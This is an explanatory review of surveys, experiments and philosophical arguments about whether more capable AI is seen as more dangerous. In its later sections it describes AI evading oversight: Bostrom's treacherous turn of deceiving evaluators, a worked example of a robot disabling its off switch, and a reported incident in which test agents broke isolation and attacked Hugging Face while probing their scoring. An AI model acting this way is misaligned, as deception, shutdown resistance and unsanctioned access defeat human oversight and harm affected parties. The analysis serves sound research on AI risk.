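Sentience had less consistent effects. It made AI seem more harmful in the second experiment, but not in the third or fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment assumed a feeling machine would also act independently, since they rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the non-sentient one. The later experiments stated whether Corion was autonomous, so participants had less room to assume it. The researchers ran the third experiment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and think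 the change in news coverage may also have affected the answers.

Autonomy did not increase support for bans in any of the experiments. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what one AI can do may have little influence on people's policy preferences. That explains only part of the result, because Corion's autonomy did change answers to the questions about harm, which also concerned AI in general. The proposed bans may also have seemed irrelevant, since one would have stopped the development of AI-enhanced humans and another that of sentient AI, and neither would have stopped an office assistant from choosing its own goals.

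A simpler explanation is that any effect on policy was too small to detect. People who saw more harm in AI favoured bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If autonomy affected support for bans only by increasing perceived harm, the expected effect on support would be roughly the effect on harm multiplied by that correlation. The table compares that expected effect with the smallest effect that would have been statistically significant in each experiment.

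| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm (d) | Correlation between harm and support for bans | Expected effect on support (d) | Smallest significant effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Third | 741 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In each case the expected effect is too small to reach significance. The first experiment found an effect on support of 0.12, close to the expected 0.14, though chance could easily have produced it. The fourth found almost exactly zero. So the experiments are compatible with autonomy having either no effect on support for bans or a slight one that wouldn't make much difference to a vote.

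### What written descriptions leave out

In all the OmegaAI and Corion studies, participants read about the system and never used it. Myers and Everett asked them to suppose that the experts' assessments of OmegaAI were "entirely correct". People who use a real AI have to judge its ability from what it does, and they may disagree. A program that writes a good essay and then gets a simple sum wrong could seem brilliant or stupid. Telling participants how intelligent the system is removes this uncertainty.

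Some descriptions also encouraged participants to draw conclusions from intelligence. In Study 1a, the description ended with a question about what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence. Participants with no view on whether intelligent machines are kind may have answered anyway, which could exaggerate the link between intelligence and morality. However, this would not explain why the link was often stronger for OmegaAI than for Tom.

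Incidental wording may also affect the results. Pauketat and colleagues referred to Corion as "they" and gave it coworkers and an unfair boss, which may have led people to think of it as a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment that tests the effect of such language. Participants give their views on AI before and after reading a set of articles that describe an AI system in either human-like or mechanical terms. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The experiment doesn't vary the system's ability, so a study of intelligence would need to combine it with descriptions of more and less capable systems.

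Myers and Everett varied intelligence and morality separately, so participants told that OmegaAI was highly intelligent had to guess how moral it was, and those told that it was highly moral had to guess how intelligent it was. Landy and colleagues compared brilliant and stupid human wrongdoers with the same bad intentions, but nobody made that comparison with AIs. The studies therefore cannot show whether people multiply an AI's capability by its intent. An experiment that told participants the AI's capability, its intent and how often it made mistakes would show how much ability adds to the perceived danger when people don't have to guess the rest.

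A danger rating also doesn't show how someone would behave towards an AI. Myers and Everett suggest letting people watch an AI perform, take its advice or play games in which they must decide whether to trust it. These games could show whether someone who calls an AI dangerous would still give it money or follow its instructions.

Descriptions of AI also go out of date quickly. Participants in Pilot C began with a system "comparable to current AI models". As models improve, repeating the study with the same wording would mean starting from a more capable AI, even a few years later.

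## Surveys of public fear of AI and reactions to displays of its ability

OmegaAI and Corion were fictional, whereas pollsters ask about AI systems that people have used, heard of or expect to see. Pollsters can't change how capable those systems are, but they can record whether people worry that AI isn't good enough for the work companies give it or that it is too good. Many people seem to have both worries, and the balance between them depends heavily on the question asked.

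### What a job requires and what AI seems to offer

Before 2025, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They proposed that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the qualities the job needs. They chose six jobs where the use of AI was controversial: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist.

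Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination a person should have to do each job well. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much of each quality AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, from 0 (not at all afraid) to 100 (extremely afraid).

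The researchers counted how many of the eight requirements each participant thought AI could meet. In a hypothetical example, a participant thinks a good judge should score 90 for fairness and 40 for warmth, and that AI could reach 80 for fairness and 50 for warmth. AI then meets the requirement for warmth but not for fairness. The count ignores the size of the gap, so falling short by 1 point counts the same as falling short by 80.

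People reported about 1 point less fear for each additional requirement they thought AI met. Someone who thought it met all eight would report only about 8 points less fear than someone who thought it met none. The count explained just 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, but about 40% of the variation in averages for each job in each country, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. So the count helps to predict which jobs a country will fear most, but is of little use for predicting any one person's fear.

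The results suggest that people worry about inadequate AI, but what they think it lacks may not be competence. Four of the eight qualities (warm, sincere, tolerant and fair) concern warmth or morality, so someone could fear an AI care worker because it can't be sincere without thinking it unintelligent.

The potential people saw in AI did not by itself predict their fear, either for individuals or for countries. This counts against a simple claim that intelligence inspires fear, but the measure of potential mixed intelligence with warmth, and people might fear one and welcome the other. When Dong and colleagues put the job's requirements, AI's potential and the count into a single model, participants who saw more potential in AI were slightly more afraid. Ability beyond what a job needs may therefore be a little alarming, but the researchers had calculated the count from the other two measures,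 so the separate effects are hard to interpret.

Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were among the two most feared roles in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17. Countries differed from one another much more than groups of answers drawn at random from the whole survey did. Neither national wealth, religiosity, the rule of law nor investment in AI reliably predicted these differences.

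In China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, fear did not fall as AI met more requirements. Dong and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. Predictions based on the number of requirements met also underestimated the fear of AI judges, so people seem to have some objection to them that the eight qualities do not cover.

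Participants also guessed how afraid of AI other people in their country were. The share who guessed too high ranged from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. People who are only mildly worried themselves may therefore find it easy to believe that the public is terrified of AI when they read it.

### Expecting a clever AI to deceive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. It becomes better at hiding what it will do as it grows more intelligent. In one survey, researchers asked 325 people how plausible and how probable they found such scenarios. Participants also rated the risks of ordinary, narrow AI and took personality tests for the *Dark Triad*: narcissism, psychopathy (callousness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

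Machiavellianism and psychopathy each helped predict how much risk participants saw in narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for the overlap among the three dark traits and for five standard personality traits. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the dark traits were also related to how they judged the deception scenarios. People may partly use themselves as a model when they imagine what a clever machine would do, but the survey didn't test this.

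The link may depend on the measure. Stein et al. (2024) tested the same three traits as predictors of 298 people's general attitudes to AI. They highlight that agreeable and younger people tended to have more favourable attitudes, while people more susceptible to conspiracy beliefs tended to have less favourable ones.

The 325 participants read scenarios in which the AI's deception always increased with its intelligence, so their ratings can't show whether they thought intelligence made deception more likely. Testing that would have required a second set of scenarios in which a less intelligent AI attempted the same deception.

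Asking people directly what would make an AI dangerous can also exaggerate the effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, in which 59% thought AI systems that could perceive and feel would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without feelings, and 14% disagreed. But when Pauketat and colleagues described an assistant as sentient, the effect on perceived harm was inconsistent.

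Researchers have rarely asked the public about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, published between 2011 and early 2025, and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence in the empirical studies. Most of the evidence on fear of highly capable AI therefore comes from recent polls.

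### Errors, misuse and loss of control

People who doubt a chatbot's facts think it isn't capable enough, while those who expect AI to take over their jobs usually think it can do the work or soon will. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Such trucks would threaten his job only if they could drive reliably.

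The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March, covered both kinds of worry. Asked how often they could "trust the information generated by AI", 49% answered "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever", almost the same shares as in April 2025. Since then, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had risen from 44% to 55%.

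Opinions of AI worsened without a matching fall in trust in its information. This suggests people had become more worried about what AI can do, rather than about its mistakes, but the pollsters did not ask for reasons. Fear of job losses isn't always fear of ability, because employers can replace workers with AI that does the job badly.

Interviewers in the March poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been "proven" more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, sees this as a lack of trust. But choosing both can also be sensible, since a less accurate reader may notice something that a more accurate one misses.

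Of the people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, 50% were very concerned about it and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew "hardly anything". Greater familiarity seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds, though people with strong feelings may also read more about AI or claim to know more.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked over 4,400 American adults about AI in August 2025. According to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, the most common concern was political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, for instance through AI-generated disinformation. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) covers the use of AI in science and technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September release in its series, includes a question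 about human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The October figure below is from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times.

| Date | What American respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | They worry about political chaos caused by US rivals using AI | 77% |
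| August 2025 | They worry that AI will put too many people permanently out of work | 71% |
| August 2025 | AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% |
| March 2026 | They can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | 76% |
| July 2026 | AI in science and technology will "have unintended outcomes that are harmful" | 69.5% |
| September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
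| October 2026 | It is "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control | about 80% |

We can't tell which worry is greatest, because the shares are too similar and come from very different questions. Two items about false information also describe different dangers. The March question covers mistakes, which should become rarer as AI improves, while the August poll covers deliberate disinformation, which a better AI would make more convincing. "Unintended outcomes" could mean either a faulty system or a very able one that nobody can stop.

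In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In both cases, a more able AI would be more dangerous. The question didn't offer accidents as an option, so it can't show how many people mainly fear incompetent AI. Axios' older *Exclusive poll* (2023) did mention accidents. It reports that 86% of 1,001 voters surveyed from 18 to 21 July 2023 thought AI could "accidentally" cause a catastrophic event. About three in four Democrats and Republicans thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

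Survey answers about human extinction depend heavily on whether the question is about what AI could do or what it is likely to do. In September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably agree. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters held from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

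A Politico poll held from 13 to 15 September asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said it would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make 63%, close to the "two-thirds" in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A headline writer could accurately report from these polls that a sixth, a quarter or three-quarters of Americans think AI may wipe out humanity.

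### Whether warnings of extinction displace other worries

People can expect a disaster and still not treat it as urgent. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. Perhaps they felt powerless to prevent it or thought it was far off. They may also have agreed with the pollster without thinking much about it.

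Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or treating people unfairly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim between February and June 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

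Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The estimates below compare participants who saw the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

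| Experiment | Rating of present harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
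| Third | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is in the direction the critics would expect, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more participants. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and that the present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

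For the "capability" question, respondents judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions because they recognised that this wording mixed ability with likelihood. The headlines may therefore have made AI seem more powerful, or just made a catastrophe seem more probable.

Reading five headlines is also very different from following months of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings concern individuals and leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Even if the public worries about two problems, a government office with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both.

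### Distrust of AI companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of respondents said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot. The pollsters didn't ask whether people doubted the leaders' honesty or their ability to control what they build. The difference matters for how a company could regain trust, because the studies of accountants and companies found that people forgive an error more readily than a lie.

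Eighty-six per cent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An outside inspector could catch both careless and dishonest companies. In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

People also want humans to supervise AI systems. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as parole, loans or priority for a medical procedure. People who object may think AI would decide badly, or that no machine should have such power even if it decides well.

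### Defeats at chess and Go

In a public contest, people can see what a machine can do instead of having to imagine it. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He said afterwards, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid."

Kasparov said he was afraid of Deep Blue, although it could only play chess and was no danger to him except as a chess player. He attributed the fear to not understanding the machine, which isn't quite the same as fearing its ability. A strong human opponent might have beaten him with moves he could follow.

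Kasparov may have overrated Deep Blue as well. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports, based on what Deep Blue developer Murray Campbell told him, that a software bug caused a puzzling move in the first game and that Kasparov took the move as a sign of very deep calculation. If this account is right, an error made the machine seem more intelligent. Kasparov also suspected that people had helped the computer during the match, which IBM denied.

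In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. *Us vs. Them* (Oh et al., 2017) reports interviews with 22 people about the match. The interviewees described AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human being, and feared that AI might one day threaten human existence.

AlphaGo was as harmless as Deep Blue, so the interviewees were worried about what its success implied for later systems. The contest may have added to their alarm by setting a machine against a man who represented humanity. The same program might have caused much less dread as a Go tutor. Because the study had only 22 interviewees, it can show what the reaction was like but not how common it was.

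### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in

The two displays of ability in 2026 involved systems that could do real damage. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

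In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This counts as harm by design because the agents did the damage in pursuit of another goal.

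If displays of ability frighten people, opinion of AI should have worsened after these events. Quinnipiac polled people in March, before both events, and in September, after both. All three polls in the table included the same question about whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
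| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points before either event and then hardly changed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, chance could produce a difference of nearly 5 points between them, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed, though a large one is unlikely.

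But the question concerns daily life, and someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm at home or at work. The March release has no question about human survival to compare with September's 73%. The closest comparison is the 2023 poll, in which about three in four voters already thought AI could threaten the human race. Its wording was different, but the result suggests that concern about survival was widespread long before the break-in.

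Comparing polls with different wording could easily make it seem that the break-in increased fear of AI when it didn't. In the poll Jain describes, taken shortly before the break-in, 27% thought extinction likely. In Politico's poll, taken two months after it, 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. But people can see a significant risk in something they think unlikely, as most do with house fires.

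Other news reached the public between July and September. The Blaze notes that Politico's interviews took place just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone. Their warnings also prompted the company's chief executive to call for slower development. Even a clear change in opinion could have been due to these warnings rather than the break-in.

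The break-in involved both a capable AI system and human mistakes in containing it. People who read about it could conclude that the agents were frighteningly skilled, that they were willing to do damage, or that OpenAI was careless. Each conclusion is a reason to see more danger, but each calls for a different remedy, and a general survey question about AI can't distinguish between them. Pollsters would have to ask the same people, before and after such an event, how capable they think AI is, what they expect it to do with that ability, and how well they think its developers can control it.

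## Arguments over whether a more intelligent machine is more dangerous

Pollsters measure how many people worry about capable AI but seldom ask why. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have published their reasoning, so readers can check it. They often start from the same intuitions that ordinary people showed in the experiments, but some think those intuitions make people worry too much about intelligent machines, and others think too little.

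### What people picture when they hear "intelligence"

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people fear intelligence too little because they associate the word with book learning. He made this argument in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008. He writes that people picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of only 120, so intelligence seems a minor advantage. They then imagine a superintelligent machine as very good at chess or mathematics, but not as far better than any human at persuading people or planning years ahead, although these abilities also depend on the brain.

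Yudkowsky would rather compare humans with other animals than professors with billionaires. He objects to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, since guns exist only because intelligent animals invented them. Early humans had no real claws or armour, and an observer would have had little reason to expect that they would one day drive tanks.

The comparison shows how much intelligence can achieve, but not how quickly, or how much one intelligent being can achieve alone. Humans took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to tanks, and each generation built on what earlier ones had learned. A genius alone on the savannah would still have been in danger from a lion. An AI might be less limited by time and isolation, since it could start with everything people have written down and many copies of it could run at once, but human history can't support that claim.

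Yudkowsky's claim about what people picture is easier to test. If people underrate the danger because they think of book learning, they should become more worried when told that intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. Myers and Everett used that definition in two studies, and participants still didn't judge the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous, perhaps because they also assumed that it had better intentions. However, a one-sentence definition may not be enough to change what people picture when they think of intelligence.

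Yudkowsky doesn't think that capability alone makes an AI dangerous. In what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to bake any. He finds the same mistake in the argument that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that we should because it could cure diseases. Both arguments leave out motive, the second factor in Singer's formula.

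### When smarter stops being safer

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts from the opposite intuition, that a more capable machine is safer. He imagines a period in which AI drives vehicles and controls weapons. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians, and investigators find that the AI made errors of judgement. Engineers then build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer.

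Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results. The AI had cooperated only while people could still stop it. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*, and it is the scenario behind the survey on AI deception.

In this story, the accident record measures harm from mistakes, which does fall as systems improve. It contains no information about deliberate harm, because the AI has not yet had a good opportunity to cause any.

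Bayes' rule shows why testing may not help much. Suppose researchers think an AI is 80% likely to have harmless goals, and that an AI with harmless goals passes a safety test 99% of the time (both numbers are invented). How much a pass should reassure them depends on how well an AI with harmful goals can hide those goals.

| AI with harmful goals | Chance that it passes | Belief that the goals are harmless, after a pass |
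|---|---|---|
| Too limited to hide them | 20% | 95% |
| Good at hiding them | 95% | 81% |

Passing the test is strong evidence about the limited AI but almost none about the clever one. Even ten independent passes would raise the researchers' confidence in the clever AI only from 80% to 86%.

A critic could fairly object that the theory is too hard to refute if behaviour is the only evidence, since a safe AI and a dangerous one that is waiting would both behave well. But researchers can also examine how a system works inside. The theory also requires the AI to become good at deception before it first tries to deceive anyone. An AI that improved gradually might make clumsy attempts first, which would warn people.

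Bostrom accepts that a treacherous turn need not involve a long deception. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make him happier. Researchers who tested the AI before then would find no hidden plan, because it would not have one.

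### Danger without malice

Bostrom's story depends on a very intelligent AI having goals that conflict with ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers the objection that such an intelligent AI would know better. A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A skilled enough planner could use that skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

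Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely harmful goals are or how easy it would be to build a given goal into a machine.

If the thesis is true, we cannot be certain from an AI's intelligence whether it is kind or cruel. Anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be kind or must be cold is relying on something other than logic, such as experience of people.

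The second part of the argument is about how harmless-sounding goals can lead to harm. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to share them. For example, an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist and if nobody changes the goal.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to questions from the public. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. He compared humanity to ants living where an engineer plans to build a hydroelectric dam. The engineer doesn't hate ants, but the water will drown them. He added, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as steps towards its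 goal, and might take those resources from people.

This is harm by design as defined earlier, because the engineer accepts the harm in order to build the dam. Hawking's slogan leaves out the condition, stated in his next sentence, that the AI's goals must differ from ours. A very competent dam builder who cared about ants would be good for them. In Hawking's argument, danger is still the product of two factors, but any serious difference in goals replaces hostile intent, and an AI could have such a difference without feeling hostile to anyone.

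A machine can have a reason to resist control even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. In one example, a robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. It could instead try to disable the switch, but anyone who caught it would turn it off at once.

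| Chance that someone catches the robot | Success if it leaves the switch alone | Success if it tries to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 94.1% |

A robot does better to leave the switch alone until it is skilful enough to get caught less than 10% of the time. After that, it does better to disable the switch. This is the pivot that Bostrom describes, and it happens without any change in the robot's goal, any desire for power or any dislike of people.

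In this example, disabling the switch can improve the robot's chance of success by at most 9.5 percentage points. The robot would therefore never have a reason to tamper with the switch if its designers made it count tampering as a loss worth 10 points or more. Much of the disagreement about dangerous AI is about whether engineers can reliably give a very capable system a limit like this one.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

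In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, human conquerors wanted power because natural selection gave their particular species of primate that drive, not because they were clever. He finds it telling that hardly anyone imagines AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

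In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Animals that compete for mates and food evolved drives to survive and dominate, they wrote, but intelligence does not create those drives any more than horns do. AI did not evolve, so it has no such drives unless somebody builds them in.

Pinker's diagnosis has some experimental support, which Yudkowsky himself cites. In 1996 Barrett and Keil gave participants stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time, as a person would. People who think of a machine this way could easily assume it has a person's ambitions too.

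But Bostrom shares Pinker's main premise. Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker's conclusion that an AI need not want to rule and Bostrom's conclusion that it need not want to be kind both follow from this premise.

Commenters on the online debate *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* object that Pinker doesn't deal with instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Evolution explains why animals value survival for its own sake, but survival is also useful to anything with a task to finish. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot disables its off switch to finish the task, without any of the drives that Pinker and LeCun say it would lack.

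The objection is only partly fair to Pinker. In the 2015 essay, he considers an AI so good at achieving one goal, such as obtaining energy, that it sacrifices others, such as human safety. He replies that engineers build safeguards into table saws and space heaters and would do the same for AI, with plenty of time to learn from early versions. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a machine that sacrificed everything to make paperclips "artificially stupid", and unlike anything an advanced society would build and put in charge.

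Calling the paperclip machine stupid doesn't make it less dangerous. Bostrom anticipates this objection when he warns that a system can fail our standards of good sense and still be very powerful. Pinker's claim that nobody would build such a machine and give it power is a more useful objection, because it addresses how likely the danger is.

That claim depended partly on the pace of AI progress, which Pinker called "hype-defyingly slow". That description is hard to maintain after models such as Mythos Preview. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that a leading company's safeguards can fail. But table saws became safer after people lost fingers, and Pinker expected engineers to learn from failures that people notice and survive. The example is less reassuring if an early failure could leave no chance to correct it, or if the system can hide the failure.

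Pinker also discusses a human villain who uses robots for mass murder. The villain would have to want pointless slaughter, be a brilliant inventor, and recruit a team that never blundered or betrayed him. Pinker multiplies these probabilities and finds that the product is tiny. Capable AI changes this calculation, because a villain who could delegate the inventing to it would need less brilliance and fewer accomplices.

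### Machines that are too stupid

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that the real trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world, while people worry that they will become too smart and take it over. A program that wrongly refuses someone a loan does harm because it assesses the applicant inaccurately, and a better program would do less harm.

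William Hertling, in a blog post about early AI, gives two more examples. Trading programs could cause an economic collapse without understanding what they had done, and autonomous drones could kill on orders without making any judgement of their own. A teacher of AI who asked Hawking the first question had a similar view. He told his students that AI, like any complex code that people don't fully understand, is dangerous because it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases.

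All of this harm comes from blunders. Such harm has happened many times, so the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for a treacherous turn. Domingos and Hertling treat an AI as an operator with no hostile aims, and more ability makes such an operator less dangerous.

Bostrom can accept everything Domingos says about present machines, and his own story begins with a truck that crashes because its AI is not clever enough. The two disagree about whether more intelligence will still make machines safer once they are much more capable. Listing the stupid mistakes of weak systems can't settle this, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that blunders matter less today.

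The disagreement matters because the obvious way to reduce one danger could increase the other. A company that takes Domingos's advice will make its AI more intelligent to prevent mistakes. If Bostrom is right, each improvement also brings the AI closer to the point where its goals are more dangerous than its mistakes. A company could reduce both dangers by giving an unreliable AI less authority, which limits the harm from its mistakes without making it more capable.

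### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, dispute the logic of the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means *general intelligence*, an ability like a human's but greater. In the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a given goal. This shift in meaning makes the argument invalid, even if both premises are true.

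They test whether one meaning of intelligence could serve for both. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them. If the AI has general intelligence far beyond ours, it should be able to do the same. It might then give up a pointless or cruel goal, which would put the orthogonality thesis in doubt.

Now suppose the machine has only instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go already have superhuman skill of this kind, but they threaten nobody because they can't reason about anything except the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off.

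Müller and Cannon imagine a program called AlphaGo+++ that can work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume a system could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

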